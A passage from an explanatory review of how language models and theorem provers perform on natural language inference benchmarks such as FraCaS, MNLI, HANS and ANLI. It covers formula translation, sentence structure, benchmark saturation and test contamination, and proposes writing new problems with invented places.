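| Word relations | 50 | 51 | 61 | 61 | 51 | 50 |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 54 | 52 |

When the model wrote formulas before answering, its own answers improved on everything except monotonicity, where they stayed at the level of guessing. Noble and colleagues think the formulas help mostly by directing the model's attention to the logical relation between the sentences. But accuracy on neutral quantifier pairs fell from 97% to 29%, because the model began to predict logical relations where there were none.

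The prover's averages overstate its performance because a failed proof counts as neutral, so the prover gets neutral pairs right even when the formulas are useless. The averages also leave out pairs on which Prover9 reported an error. On the entailed and contradicted pairs, where a correct answer requires a proof, the prover averaged 4% on comparatives, against 83% for the model's own answers after writing formulas. The model also did better on quantifiers and conditionals, and the prover did better only on negation.

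The prover often could not link the premise's formula to the hypothesis's. If a model translates "is taller than" with differently named predicates in the premise and hypothesis, the prover treats them as unrelated and finds no proof. ccg2lambda avoids this by giving each word a fixed entry, so the same word always produces the same predicate.

Adding world knowledge created the opposite problem. On comparatives, the prover then got every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong. This would happen if the added facts contradicted each other or the premises, as with SICK's black and white motorcycle.

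A prover can do more when the text is translated into logic more accurately. *FSLI* (2025) tests a system built on formal semantics on ordering problems, which ask how several things are arranged along a line. The system solved all of them, while GPT-4 alone solved 71%. Logic-LM, which has a language model write formulas, passes them to a solver and returns faulty ones to the model for correction, solved 88%. The perfect score comes from a system designed for this one kind of problem, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The gain from adding a solver still suggests that part of GPT-4's difficulty was in the deduction itself.

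### Sentence structure and embedded statements

HANS showed that classifiers trained on MNLI often lost track of who did what to whom. TRACE-IT, an Italian test, checks prompted models for a similar weakness. The model has to decide what follows from a sentence containing an object relative clause, such as "the doctor that the actor thanked," where the first noun is not the one that acts. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters got 86% of the items right without any examples. Minerva, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for Italian, got 63%, so its Italian training did not make up for its smaller size.

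*Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) reports that a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 failed on inferences that people find easy. Placing a statement inside a larger sentence could keep the model from recognizing what followed from it. FraCaS tests inferences from embedded statements in its attitude problems. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its errors don't show how current models handle such sentences.

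### Whether entailment benchmarks still separate models

Developers of large language models rarely report entailment scores, so *Lost in Inference* tested whether the older benchmarks have become too easy, using five sets that included SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. Larger models clearly beat smaller ones on nearly every benchmark, and some scores reached 80% to 90%. No model exceeded 70% on ANLI, which consists of pairs that people wrote specifically to fool the best models of the time, although the larger models did far better there than a fine-tuned BERT.

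The researchers also trained two Llama-style models from scratch and tested them during training. After two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the model with eight billion parameters was still at chance on SNLI, MNLI and HANS. The model with 70 billion, trained on the same amount of text, was well ahead on most of the benchmarks.

These benchmarks are less useful for comparing the strongest models. The researchers examined 40 MNLI pairs that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had labeled incorrectly, and all of them left some room for interpretation. For one pair, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the model's "wrong" label. When a model's remaining errors are mostly on pairs that people disagree about, a higher score may only mean that it has become better at guessing the majority's opinion.

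FraCaS has disputed answers too, but unlike with MNLI, a semanticist can prove most of the answers to its quantifier problems from definitions. A model's wrong answer to problem 022 is therefore not a matter of opinion. *Lost in Inference* tested models from 2024 and did not include FraCaS, so it is unclear whether the suite would still separate the strongest models.

### Answers that anyone can look up

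A model can also get a FraCaS problem right because the answer was in its training data. The problems and answers have been public since 1996, MacCartney's file puts each label next to its problem, and papers on semantics discuss individual problems at length and explain the answers. Language models are trained on web pages that very probably include some of this material. *COLE* acknowledges the same risk for all its tests. Translating the suite offers little protection, since nearly all the answers stay the same and a model may recognize a problem in another language.

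Some evidence suggests that models do better on familiar tests. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* that the two models did relatively well on established tests of logical reasoning but much worse on newly released ones. The new tests may have been harder, so the drop does not prove that the models had memorized the old ones.

*Lost in Inference* looked for memorization more directly. The researchers marked a test item as contaminated if enough of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also appeared in the training text. They then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the items they had not marked:

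estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on unmarked items

If memorization had raised the scores, the gain would be positive, but it was close to zero for SNLI, MNLI and HANS. Almost none of HANS overlapped with the training text. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI did, but probably because their premises come from public sources, which do not contain the labels.

That result does not carry over to FraCaS, because the suite's text and labels are public and it is short enough for a model to memorize. The method also misses paraphrases and translations, and it requires access to the training text, which most developers of leading models do not share.

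Writing new problems avoids all of these difficulties. Problem 050, for example, could use invented places. Every resident of Velk can travel freely within Orland, and every resident of Velk is a resident of the Southern Isles. Can every resident of the Southern Isles travel freely within Orland? The correct answer is still "Don't know", but no website contains the problem and no fact about real countries could influence a model's answer.

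A matching problem should have a different answer, so that a model can't succeed by always giving the cautious answer. If every resident of the Southern Isles can travel freely within Orland, then every resident of Velk can, so the answer is Yes. Other versions should change the sentence structure as well as the names, because a model may have learned the pattern of the published problems without learning the rule behind it. If a model scores much higher on the originals than on the new versions, the original score is probably inflated. If it does well on both, memorizing the published answers can't explain its success.

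Contamination can only cast doubt on high scores, so it does not explain why ChatGPT answered No to problem 050 ten times in a row. A model that had memorized the published answer would have answered Unknown.
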